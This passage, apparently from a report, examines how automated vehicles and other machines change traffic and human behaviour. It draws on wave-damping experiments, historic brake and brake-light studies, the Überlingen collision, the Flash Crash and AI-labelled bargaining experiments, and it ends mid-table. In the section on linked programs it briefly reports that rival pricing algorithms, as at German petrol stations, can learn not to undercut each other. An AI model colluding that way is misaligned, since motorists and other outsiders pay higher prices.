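INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) describes how a light tap on the brakes can ripple back through a line of cars until traffic slows or stops for no visible reason. This happens when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one ahead.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 8 metres per second with headways of 1.5 seconds, and the first car slows to 7 metres per second. At the lower speed, the second driver wants a gap that is 1.5 metres shorter. But if that driver takes two seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 2 metres. To get back the extra half metre, the driver has to drop below 7 metres per second for a while. The third driver then faces a bigger drop in speed than the second did, and brakes harder.

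If each driver slows down 10% more than the driver in front, a slowdown of 1 metre per second grows to 6.7 metres per second after 20 cars, by which point the cars almost stop. Cars at the front of the resulting jam pull away as others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

One car can absorb the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres per second and ten seconds at 5. A car that holds 7.5 falls 25 metres further back in the first ten seconds and makes them up in the next ten. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, and the drivers behind it have no reason to brake either. But it needs 25 metres of spare road in front, which other drivers may want to use.

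### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. University of Arizona employees drove 21 or 22 vehicles, one of which could control its own speed while a person steered. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) classes that car as Level 2. The track represents a long road on which about 5% of vehicles control their own speed.

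The researchers told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth out the waves. This instruction helped isolate the controlled car's effect, but it may have made the waves stronger than in ordinary traffic. Waves appeared 55 to 161 seconds into each of the three runs, and the researchers let them continue for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove them.

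In the first run, software held a target speed that an observer had chosen, and slowed down only when the gap became too short. In the second, a trained driver did much the same by watching the speedometer. In the third, the software estimated the average speed of traffic using only the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares traffic when the wave first appeared with traffic during the best period of control in each run.

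| What controlled the car's speed | Braking events per vehicle per kilometre | Change in braking | Change in fuel use | Change in traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a speed set by an observer | 8.58 → 0.12 | −98.6% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | 9.50 → 2.27 | −76.2% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Software alone | 9.66 → 2.47 | −74.4% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

These are best cases, and the first run depended heavily on choosing the right speed. At 6.5 metres per second, braking fell by only 60%. At 7.5 it almost disappeared, but at 8 the car's target speed was higher than the traffic's speed, and the wave came back. In the third run, software working alone removed one wave, but another formed and had to be damped as well.

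There was only one run of each kind, and none lasted more than about ten minutes. But the results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the waves returned when control ended. In the second run, braking rose again to 9.43 events per kilometre once the trained driver went back to closing gaps as the other drivers did.

That run also shows that the benefit does not depend on automation. People could damp waves themselves, but they would have to judge the average speed of traffic and put up with a changing gap on every trip. This is tedious for people, so software is better suited to it.

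### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). It used 100 Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s, which the researchers expected to make up roughly 1% to 3% of traffic.

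*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a central server combined speeds from the test cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old to suggest a speed for each stretch of road. Software in each car then determined how closely to follow the suggestion.

In 97 of the cars, this software operated the ordinary adaptive cruise control by sending electronic button presses to change the maximum speed and to choose a following gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it lost points for accelerating or braking, for fuel use, and for letting the gap become too short or too long.

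The most detailed published result comes from one of the other cars, a RAV4 whose software controlled its acceleration directly. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), roadside cameras tracked the vehicles in front of and behind this car as it passed through a wave in morning rush-hour traffic. Speed variance, or how much speeds differ between vehicles and over time, was 19.6 in front of the car and 9.4 in the 400 metres behind it, which is 52% lower.

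| Stretch behind the controlled car | Speed variance, compared with the 1,400 metres in front |
|---|---|
| First 200 metres | −58% |
| First 400 metres | −52% |
| First 600 metres | −52% |
| First 800 metres | −41% |
| First 1,000 metres | −22% |
| First 1,200 metres | −11% |
| First 1,400 metres | +5% |

The effect fades after about 600 metres because human drivers start creating traffic waves again. The paper's introduction claims a 50% reduction over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the table shows no reduction over that distance.

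The effect was also weaker on the freeway than on the ring. The 52% fall in variance on the freeway is equivalent to a 31% fall in standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. In Stern and colleagues' three runs on the ring, the standard deviation of speed fell by 50% to 81%.

A wave can also weaken by itself, so comparing traffic in front of a car with traffic behind it does not prove that the car made the difference. Hayat and colleagues looked at the same wave in another lane without a controlled car and found that it spread through the whole section. This makes it more likely that the car weakened the wave, though the evidence comes from only one car and one wave.

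*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars in the wider test. On the ring, devices in each vehicle recorded its fuel use. The CIRCLES team could not do this for passing traffic on I-24, so it developed models that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and road slope, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains. The freeway savings are therefore less certain than those on the ring.

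### From smoother traffic to fewer crashes

Hayat and colleagues reasonably expected smoother traffic to be safer. A distracted driver is most likely to hit the car in front when that car slows down, so less braking gives distracted drivers fewer chances to crash.

But crashes may not fall as much as braking does. Stern and colleagues counted a braking event whenever a car slowed more sharply than a threshold based on typical braking during the waves, so most of these events probably didn't come close to a collision. In their first run, the cars also moved 14% faster once the wave had gone, which would raise the energy of any crash by about 30%. And many crashes in stop-and-go traffic happen at low speed, so preventing them might reduce vehicle damage more than deaths.

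The five-day Nashville test was too short to show whether the automated vehicles made other people's driving safer. According to Temple University, the camera system can record 260 million vehicle-miles a year, or about 3.6 million in five days. At the IIHS rate for city streets, 0.43 rear-end crashes per million miles, only one or two would have happened during the test.

Even a small effect on other drivers' crashes would matter. By the earlier calculation, a 1% share of vehicles as safe as Waymo's would reduce total crashes by about 1.2% if people kept driving as before. If those vehicles also reduced everyone else's crashes by 1.2%, the benefit would roughly double. But wave control could contribute only in heavy traffic, and citywide crash records do not yet show whether automated vehicles make other people's driving safer.

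### Cut-ins, extra lanes and ordinary cruise control

The ring had only one lane, so nobody could move into the gap in front of the controlled car. On a freeway, a driver can get ahead by moving into that gap, and the controlled car then has to slow down to rebuild it. If it brakes sharply, it may start a new wave. Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps might cause extra lane changes, which can also set off waves.

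In Nashville, a close cut-in could switch off the RAV4's controller, and the driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand. Lee and colleagues added software for less dangerous cases. In one example, a car moved in 65 metres ahead and the main controller called for heavy braking, but the added software classified the situation as safe and softened the response for 2.9 seconds. The other 97 cars relied on the cruise control itself to handle lane changes.

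A car that smooths traffic in one lane may also do little for the next lane. Keeping a whole freeway smooth might require a controlled car about every 600 metres in each lane. That would be about 2% of vehicles at the density of traffic on the ring, and about 4% at half that density. These shares are still low, but they assume even spacing. Real controlled cars would sometimes bunch together and leave long stretches without one.

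Ordinary adaptive cruise control can make waves worse. Suppose it takes two seconds to match a drop in speed, like the driver in the earlier example, but keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5. After a drop of 1 metre per second, it has to recover 0.8 metres of gap instead of 0.5, so it slows even further below the speed of the car in front. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares lines of 24 vehicles following a leader and attributes extra fuel use and emissions to commercial cruise control.

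Cruise control is spreading much faster than driverless cars, and by the forecast given earlier, about a quarter of American vehicles will have the version with lane centring by 2029. These vehicles could amplify waves with the usual software, but a fraction of them might be enough to damp the waves if they had different software and their owners switched it on in heavy traffic. Carmakers have little reason to offer such software, since most of the benefit goes to the people in the vehicles behind.

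### Why road capacity rises so little

One simulation seems at first to contradict the idea that a few automated vehicles can improve traffic. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, March 2026) uses the Intelligent Driver Model for human drivers and a learned controller for automated vehicles. It estimates the capacity of a single lane, the largest number of vehicles the lane can carry in an hour.

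| Automated share | Vehicles per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | – |
| 25% | 1,609 | +0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | +1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | +2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | +7.5% |

Capacity depends on the average time between vehicles, which falls from 2.26 seconds in the first row to 2.10 in the last. If each automated vehicle shortened this time by 0.16 seconds and human drivers did not change it, a 25% share of automated vehicles would raise capacity by only 1.8%. The simulated gain was smaller, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to human drivers' behaviour limiting what the automated vehicles can do.

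A wave, by contrast, has to pass through every vehicle in the lane, so one vehicle that does not pass it on protects those behind, even if they keep the same gaps as before. The 14% rise in flow on the ring came from clearing a jam, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured flow in nearly steady traffic, where there was little congestion to clear.

The two kinds of vehicle were also scored differently. The simulated ones earned points for staying close to a target gap. The Nashville software lost points only when the gap went outside a permitted range, so it could let the gap vary while keeping the car's speed steady. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a learned controller for I-24, reports notable fuel savings even when only a small share of vehicles is automated.

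### Slightly random bots in a colouring game

A few machines have also helped groups of people with a task unrelated to driving. Two of the researchers behind the robot-car experiment in the last section had earlier studied 4,000 people playing an online game, in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017). Each group occupied a network of 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple, and the group had five minutes to make sure no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own neighbours, and earned more if the group finished sooner.

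Groups often got stuck even though everyone was playing sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either changes colour, they only swap one clash for another, so neither has a reason to change. To reach the solution, someone may have to make a choice that looks wrong for a while.

In some groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied where they placed the bots, choosing positions with many neighbours, positions with few neighbours or random positions.

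Of the nine combinations, only 10% randomness in the positions with the most neighbours made a significant difference. The median time to finish fell by 55.6%, from 232.4 seconds to 103.1 (p = 0.015). These groups solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for all-human groups, though that difference alone could easily be chance. Testing nine combinations also makes a lucky result more likely. But when the researchers told 340 new players that they were playing with bots, the groups finished about as quickly as those in the successful condition.

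The bots helped because they mostly made sensible moves but occasionally moved at random. Bots in the same central positions that never moved at random reduced the number of clashes but left people stuck for longer in those that nobody could fix alone. Bots that moved at random 30% of the time shortened these deadlocks but caused more clashes overall. At 10%, there were fewer clashes and the deadlocks were shorter, even between people with no direct link to a bot. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions, and they worked about as well as fixing three positions in advance to colours from a known solution.

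Random braking would not help on a freeway, where a useful car is steadier than the drivers around it. But in both cases, the machine interrupted a pattern that people kept going by responding sensibly to their neighbours. The bots had an easier job in one respect, because all the players wanted the same result and nobody could take advantage of the bots' odd moves. Bots also made up 15% of each group, a much larger share than the controlled cars in Nashville.

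The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, even in the groups that finished faster. Drivers might similarly complain to a carmaker about being stuck behind a car that leaves a long gap, even if the gap saves them from braking a minute later.

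## How did earlier safety technologies affect drivers who lacked them?

Driverless cars are too new to show how other people will adapt to them over ten or twenty years. Some older safety devices have been in use that long, and for much of that time only some vehicles had them. Cars that braked better than the traffic around them hit the vehicle ahead less often, but in two cases other drivers ran into them from behind more often. One type of brake light cut rear impacts by about 35% in early trials but eventually by only about 4% in everyday traffic, and drivers getting used to it probably explains only a small part of the difference. A different problem arose in aviation in 2002, when two aircraft collided after one crew followed a machine's instructions and the other followed a person's.

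### Antilock brakes on wet roads

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. General Motors made them standard on seven 1992 models that had not offered them in 1991. In *Antilock brakes and risk of front and rear impact in two-vehicle crashes*, Evans and Gerrish (1996) used this change to study rear-end crashes.

On wet roads in Texas, the 1992 cars hit the vehicle ahead 44 times, and other vehicles hit them from behind 75 times. For the 1991 cars, the figures were 151 and 108. The ratio of hitting the vehicle ahead to being hit from behind fell from 1.40 to 0.59. Adjusted for the usual differences between model years, the ratio was 53% lower in Texas and 48% lower across the five states in the study.

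*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) reports that, on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes ran into the vehicle ahead 32% less often than cars without them, but other drivers ran into them from behind 30% more often. The second figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 60%. The researchers used side impacts to estimate how much each group of cars was on the road, assuming that antilock brakes don't affect such crashes. Evans worked for General Motors, though the company probably would not have wanted to find a rise in crashes from behind.

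In a review of research on risk-taking, the Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) said the most likely explanation is that the car behind could not stop as quickly. That would be a composition effect, caused by the mix of cars on the road, since the following driver's habits need not have changed.

When few cars have antilock brakes, each extra percentage point of cars with them cuts wet-road rear-end crashes by 0.32%, because those cars hit others less often, but adds 0.30%, because others hit them more often, so the total barely changes. If the added risk exists only because the car behind has ordinary brakes, it disappears once every car has antilock brakes, and crashes end up 32% lower. Early results would then badly understate the eventual benefit. If the added risk persists between two antilock cars, crashes fall by only about 12% (0.68 × 1.30 = 0.88).

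Evans found no overall effect of antilock brakes on dry roads. Cars with antilock brakes seemed to hit moving vehicles ahead of them 23% more often, which Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid treats as fairly convincing evidence that their drivers took more risks. But the standard error was 15 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What Munich's taxi drivers did with better brakes

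A trial in Munich provides stronger evidence of risk-taking. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which matters because cautious drivers might otherwise have chosen the better brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) reports that researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

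The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and caused more conflicts, according to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid. This behavior seems to have offset the brakes' whole benefit in number of accidents, but perhaps only part of their benefit in harm. Evans concludes that the brakes probably reduced total harm, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. But in a further year of records from the same company, taxis with and without the brakes did not differ in the number or severity of their accidents.

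Taxi drivers in Oslo who had antilock brakes also followed more closely, leaving a gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without them. That 0.6-second difference is four times the difference in Waymo's recordings. But nobody assigned the taxis at random, so drivers who liked to follow closely may have been more likely to have the newer cars.

In *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, Farmer, Lund and colleagues (1997) found that vehicles with antilock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in more crashes that killed their own occupants, especially crashes involving no other vehicle. The overall fatal crash rate hardly changed.

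Either faster driving or the brakes themselves could explain the extra deaths among occupants. Evans suggests that a driver who can still steer might miss a tree, leave the road at speed and roll over, whereas a skidding car would have hit the tree and stopped. The extra deaths are therefore not clear evidence that drivers became less careful.

### Do people use up extra safety?

Risk compensation is the idea that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which Hedlund (2000) describes as "using up" the added safety. According to *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory*, the economist Sam Peltzman proposed the idea in 1975, and the psychologist Gerald Wilde suggested a stronger version, called risk homeostasis, in 1982. In Wilde's version, people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it.

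A simple formula covers the possibilities:

actual change in harm = (1 + *f*) × change if nobody adapts

If *f* is 0, people do not change their behavior in response to a safety measure. At −0.5, their response cancels half the benefit, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1 the measure does harm, and above 0 people become more careful, which adds to the benefit. Risk homeostasis predicts that *f* will settle at −1 for any measure that leaves people's preferred risk unchanged. Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this in Munich, and the accident counts fit the prediction.

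Most other evidence suggests a smaller reaction, or none. Norwegian drivers went faster and said they were less alert after a road got street lighting, but Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that the lighting's benefit far outweighed the effect of these changes. Drivers in Newfoundland did not go faster or follow more closely after seat belts became compulsory. Peltzman's original finding, that federal vehicle standards had not reduced deaths overall, has since proved wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention. A 2023 paper gives its main result in its title, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial*.

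A minority of drivers may react much more strongly than the average. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023) matched a year of Israeli speeding tickets to records of three car safety systems. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of a tendency to break rules. The study can't show that the systems caused the speeding, but its result resembles those of the simulator experiments in which aggressive drivers took more risks around automated cars and defensive drivers did not.

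The closest parallel to a robotaxi that stops for pedestrians may be a painted crosswalk. In San Diego, drivers struck pedestrians about twice as often in marked crosswalks as in unmarked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. A later study of 2,000 sites in 30 American cities found no difference on two-lane roads, but marked crosswalks were more dangerous on busy roads with several lanes. The gap was widest for crashes in which one driver stops and another, in the next lane, hits the pedestrian. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid suggests that people in a marked crosswalk may stop looking once the first car has stopped. A pedestrian who correctly trusts a robotaxi to stop could still be hit by a human driver in the next lane.

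### The third brake light

Most research on risk compensation is about people who have the safety device. The third brake light, mounted high in the centre at the back of the car, warns the driver behind, whose own car may not have one. Its owner can't see it while driving, so has little reason to drive differently.

US rules required a center high mounted stop lamp on new cars from September 1985. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) used police records from eight states to track the lamp's effect over ten years.

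| Evidence | Source of crash reports | Fall in rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with taxis and telephone company cars, before the rule | Participants | 34–36% |
| 1986 | Police | 5.1% |
| 1987 | Police | 8.5% |
| 1988 | Police | 7.2% |
| 1989–95 | Police | 4.3% |

The researchers compared the ratio of rear impacts to other crashes in cars with and without the lamp, adjusting for the cars' age because older cars have proportionately fewer rear impacts. Without that adjustment, Florida's 1987 records make the lamp look beneficial when 1986 cars are compared with 1985 cars, with a 7% fall, but harmful when they are compared with 1980 cars, with a 20% rise.

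Trials of the high-mounted brake lamp implied that it would reduce rear-end crashes by about 35%, but the actual reduction was 4.3%. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (Mortimer, 1999) overstates this gap by comparing an expected reduction of 50% with an actual 4%. The trials' figure of about 50% covered only crashes in which the front car was braking, which were about two-thirds of the total.

The fall from 8.5% to 4.3% is probably due to loss of novelty, since the states and the method stayed the same while drivers got used to the lamp. This fall accounts for about 4 of the 31 percentage points between the trials and the lasting effect. The other 27 or so are the difference between the trials and the lamp's best year in general use.

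The lamp's effect was significantly smaller in 1986, when few cars had one, than in 1987. This is evidence against novelty as another possible explanation for those points. If drivers in the 1970s had reacted strongly to a lamp they had never seen, the effect should have been largest in 1986. An earlier government estimate for the summer of 1986 was higher, at 15%, but it used far fewer crashes and its margin of error extended down to 7% or lower.

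Most of the gap seems to come from differences between the trials and ordinary traffic, although Kahane and Hertz doubt that different kinds of data could explain the whole decline. One possible reason is that trial participants reported minor collisions that never reached the police. If the lamp mainly prevented those, police records would miss much of its benefit. But within the police records, the lamp was if anything slightly more effective in crashes serious enough to need a tow truck. Mortimer blames the original research, which he thinks had little evidence for mounting the lamp high and no valid theory of how drivers respond.

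If drivers came to rely on the lamp and reacted more slowly to cars with only two ordinary brake lights, the effect was probably small. A large effect would have caused more rear impacts to cars without the lamp, and the lamp's measured advantage would have grown, but it shrank.

The measured advantage would also shrink if the lamp protected cars without one. A driver can sometimes see the lamp of the car two ahead through the windows of the car in between and brake early, which protects the middle car whether or not it has a lamp. This benefit should have kept growing as more cars had lamps, but the measured effect showed no significant trend from 1989 to 1995, by which time most cars had one. Light trucks, which got the lamp several years later, had 5% fewer rear impacts with it, close to the lasting effect in cars.

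The lamps' lasting effect was small but worthwhile. Kahane and Hertz estimated that they would prevent at least 92,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck had one, although they had little or no effect on deaths. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) found a similar 5% reduction in insurance claims from 1986 to 1991.

### Automatic emergency braking

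Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a vehicle ahead. Cars with it hit the vehicle in front half as often as similar cars without it, and had 56% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016). Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer of these crashes and 20% fewer with injuries. Many of the people spared a crash were in the car ahead, which may not have had the system.

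The same research found that other drivers ran into cars with automatic braking 20% more often, but hit cars with only a warning 13% less often. This pattern fits the explanation for antilock brakes. A warning may make the driver slow down sooner and more gently, whereas automatic braking can stop the car abruptly in front of a driver following too closely.

The net benefit of the first few equipped cars is therefore smaller than the headline figure. If 1% of cars have automatic braking, rear-end crashes fall by 0.5% because those cars hit others less often, but rise by 0.2% because others hit them more often, for a net fall of 0.3%. The extra crashes should become rarer as the cars behind get automatic braking too.

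Some studies use a method that can't detect this side effect. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* compares how often pickups hit others with how often others hit them. If the first rate fell by 50% and the second rose by 20%, the ratio of the first to the second would fall by 58%, and the increase in pickups being hit would look like an extra benefit. The pickup study also calculated crashes per registered vehicle, which avoids the problem.

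Newer systems can brake from higher speeds. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a tougher test, compared with three of the first ten small SUVs a year earlier. The test does not measure what happens to the car behind.

Waymo's cars have done better than this precedent suggests, since their crash records show no rise in how often people hit them from behind. An automated vehicle controls its speed all the time and can often slow down early enough to avoid a hard stop, while an emergency braking system acts only at the last moment.

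### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were at the same height on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions for avoiding them. When two aircraft have it, the units coordinate so that one crew's instruction is to climb and the other's is to descend.

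A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while part of the ground warning system was switched off for maintenance. German accident investigators later reconstructed the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
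| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The aircraft would almost certainly have missed if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if both had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below.

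The controller lacked the technology, since the TCAS instructions did not appear on the ground displays. The Boeing's crew reported theirs, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not take in the report. The investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that some of the guidance treated it as a backup to the controller, so the Tupolev's crew was not simply being careless.

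In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. The International Civil Aviation Organization did not change its procedures until November 2003, after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

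Engineers also made the software better at detecting when the other aircraft was not complying and at reversing its own instruction in response. This made the system less dependent on people following the new procedure. European rules required existing airliners to use this version from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

Road authorities can't rely on the first remedy to the same extent. Airline pilots train for a specific instruction and must follow it, but nobody trains ordinary drivers to respond to a robotaxi, so its software has to handle whatever those drivers do.

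### Where the comparison with driverless cars breaks down

The brake light's effect took about three years to settle, then stayed roughly level for seven. By that time drivers were seeing the lamp every day. Waymo's cars account for one mile in 16,000, which is too few for most Americans to have begun getting used to them, so any similar period of adjustment would start at different times in different cities.

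Munich's taxi drivers could use their better brakes to drive faster. In a robotaxi, the company makes that choice instead of the passenger. When Waymo made its cars more assertive, it may have given up some of their safety margin for quicker trips, much as the taxi drivers did. A company can make this change across a whole fleet overnight with one software update.

Other drivers also couldn't exploit the older devices. They couldn't tell whether the car ahead had antilock brakes, and a third brake light gave them no reason to push in front of a car that had one. A robotaxi is easy to recognise and often gives way, so the older records can't show whether people will exploit it more as they get to know it.

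The hardest effect to measure, even with long records, is a change in how carefully everyone drives. The American studies of brakes and brake lights compared equipped and unequipped cars in the same traffic. If a device had made everyone slightly less careful around all vehicles, crashes would have risen in both groups and the comparison would not have shown the increase.

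## Which findings carry over to other AI deployments?

People may treat a machine differently from a person even when both act in the same way, and of the traffic findings, this one carries over best. The estimate of prevented crashes is harder to transfer. Replacing a tenth of drivers with safe automated vehicles prevents roughly a tenth of crashes, but if one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, replacing a tenth of the people who might cause it hardly lowers the risk.

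### Five features of road traffic

The results so far depend on five features of traffic, and few other settings share them all.

| Feature | Effect in traffic | Where it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Most harm comes from separate encounters between two parties | Crashes fall roughly in step with the automated share | Financial markets, overloaded review queues, catastrophes |
| Both sides can be hurt | Drivers have a reason not to push ahead of a robotaxi | Bargaining and shopping |
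| Everyone knows most of the rules | People can usually predict what the other side will do | Groups that are still working out their rules |
| Authorities count crashes | Researchers can compare machines with people | Most dealings with AI agents |
| Machines replace people slowly | People and regulators have years to adjust | Software work |

The earlier crash formula adds up separate encounters, so it assumes that one crash does not make the next more likely. Trades in a financial market are not independent, because each one can change the price for everyone else.

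### Linked programs in financial markets

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts helped set off the Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in American markets. E-minis are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, put the contracts' value at more than $4 billion.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time.

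CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, pushed up the volume, and the selling program sold faster in response. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *n* times within a minute, counting the first sale. That adds *n* to the minute's volume, so the program sells another 0.09*n* contracts in the next minute. If *n* is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 more and the effect dies away, but if *n* is 12, each sale leads to 1.08 more and selling keeps growing even if nobody else wants to trade more than before.

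According to the official report, whose lessons Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted, heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market has enough willing buyers, and selling programs and trading algorithms can together drive buyers away quickly.

The selling program did what its user asked, but it was not an aligned agent as defined here, because it did not account for harm to others. A better program might have avoided the crash that day, but Chilton found no single cause. Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets, buyers were becoming scarce, and traders who profit from price differences carried the shock to other markets within minutes.

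Programs can also harm outsiders without causing an accident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents, and includes a case study of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations. If two competitors' pricing programs learn not to undercut each other, both firms gain and motorists pay more.

Collusion between programs can cause harm only when both competing sellers use them, whereas in traffic, encounters between two automated vehicles should be the safest kind. If sellers compete in random pairs, collusion could affect only 1% of pairs when a tenth of sellers use such programs, but 25% when half do. A trial in which few sellers use them could therefore miss nearly all of the harm.

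### When traders expect algorithms

The Flash Crash is mainly evidence about how programs affect each other. *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) studied how people react to programs, using small laboratory markets. In each market, six men traded an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 rounds. Its true value started at 360 units and fell by 24 each round, and everyone had a table showing this. Even so, prices in such markets tend to rise far above the true value and then crash.

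In 12 markets, traders knew that they were dealing only with people. In another 12, the researchers had told traders that an algorithm might be taking part. Bubbles were clearly smaller in the second group. No algorithm traded in either group, so the difference is due to behavioural adaptation rather than a composition effect. Behavioural adaptation is much harder to isolate on a road. Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that people may have expected more rational trading or felt less excited.

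Announcing that algorithms might be present may not always improve prices. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues) cites two later experiments in which it did not.

In one experiment, Australian students could launch simple trading robots while also trading by hand. Robots took part in two-thirds to four-fifths of trades but did not significantly change the size of price bubbles. The average gap between price and true value was 179 cents without robots and 161 to 209 cents with them, depending on the rules. Sudden price jumps and crashes were significantly more common only when the rules penalised students for not using a robot.

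This is a limited test of replacing people with safer agents, because the robots followed prices the students had chosen. The robots mostly saved students the effort of placing orders, whereas an automated vehicle replaces the driver's judgement. In one session, students launched 35 robots in the first round but kept stopping and replacing them, so only about five were running at any time.

### Bargaining with an AI

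Someone who offers an AI a bad deal usually risks only a refusal. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how much the AI's side can lose as a result. They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Some players appeared to the others as AI, but a person made every decision.

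In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less (£0.725 a round compared with £0.879). The others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. So someone who sends an AI to bargain could lose money even if it bargains exactly as they would have.

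The human side caused the whole difference, so this is the clearest parallel to other people's reactions cancelling a machine's benefit. But the group had 12 points to share regardless of the labels, so one player's loss could be another's gain, whereas both sides usually lose in a crash.

People sometimes cooperate more with an AI than with another person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and could talk to their partner before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more often when the partner was an AI. Their most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move when playing a person and to cooperate every time when playing the AI. The paper suggests that the AI's own behaviour may explain this difference. In the one-off games described earlier, where people exploited cooperative machines, the machine could not talk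 or respond later.

A label can also make people less aggressive. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both bidders paid their final bids but only the higher bidder won. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so both keep bidding past the value of the prize.

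As in the Delft test with a disguised car, the researchers separated what people believed from what they actually faced.

| What changed | Effect on the median final price |
|---|---|
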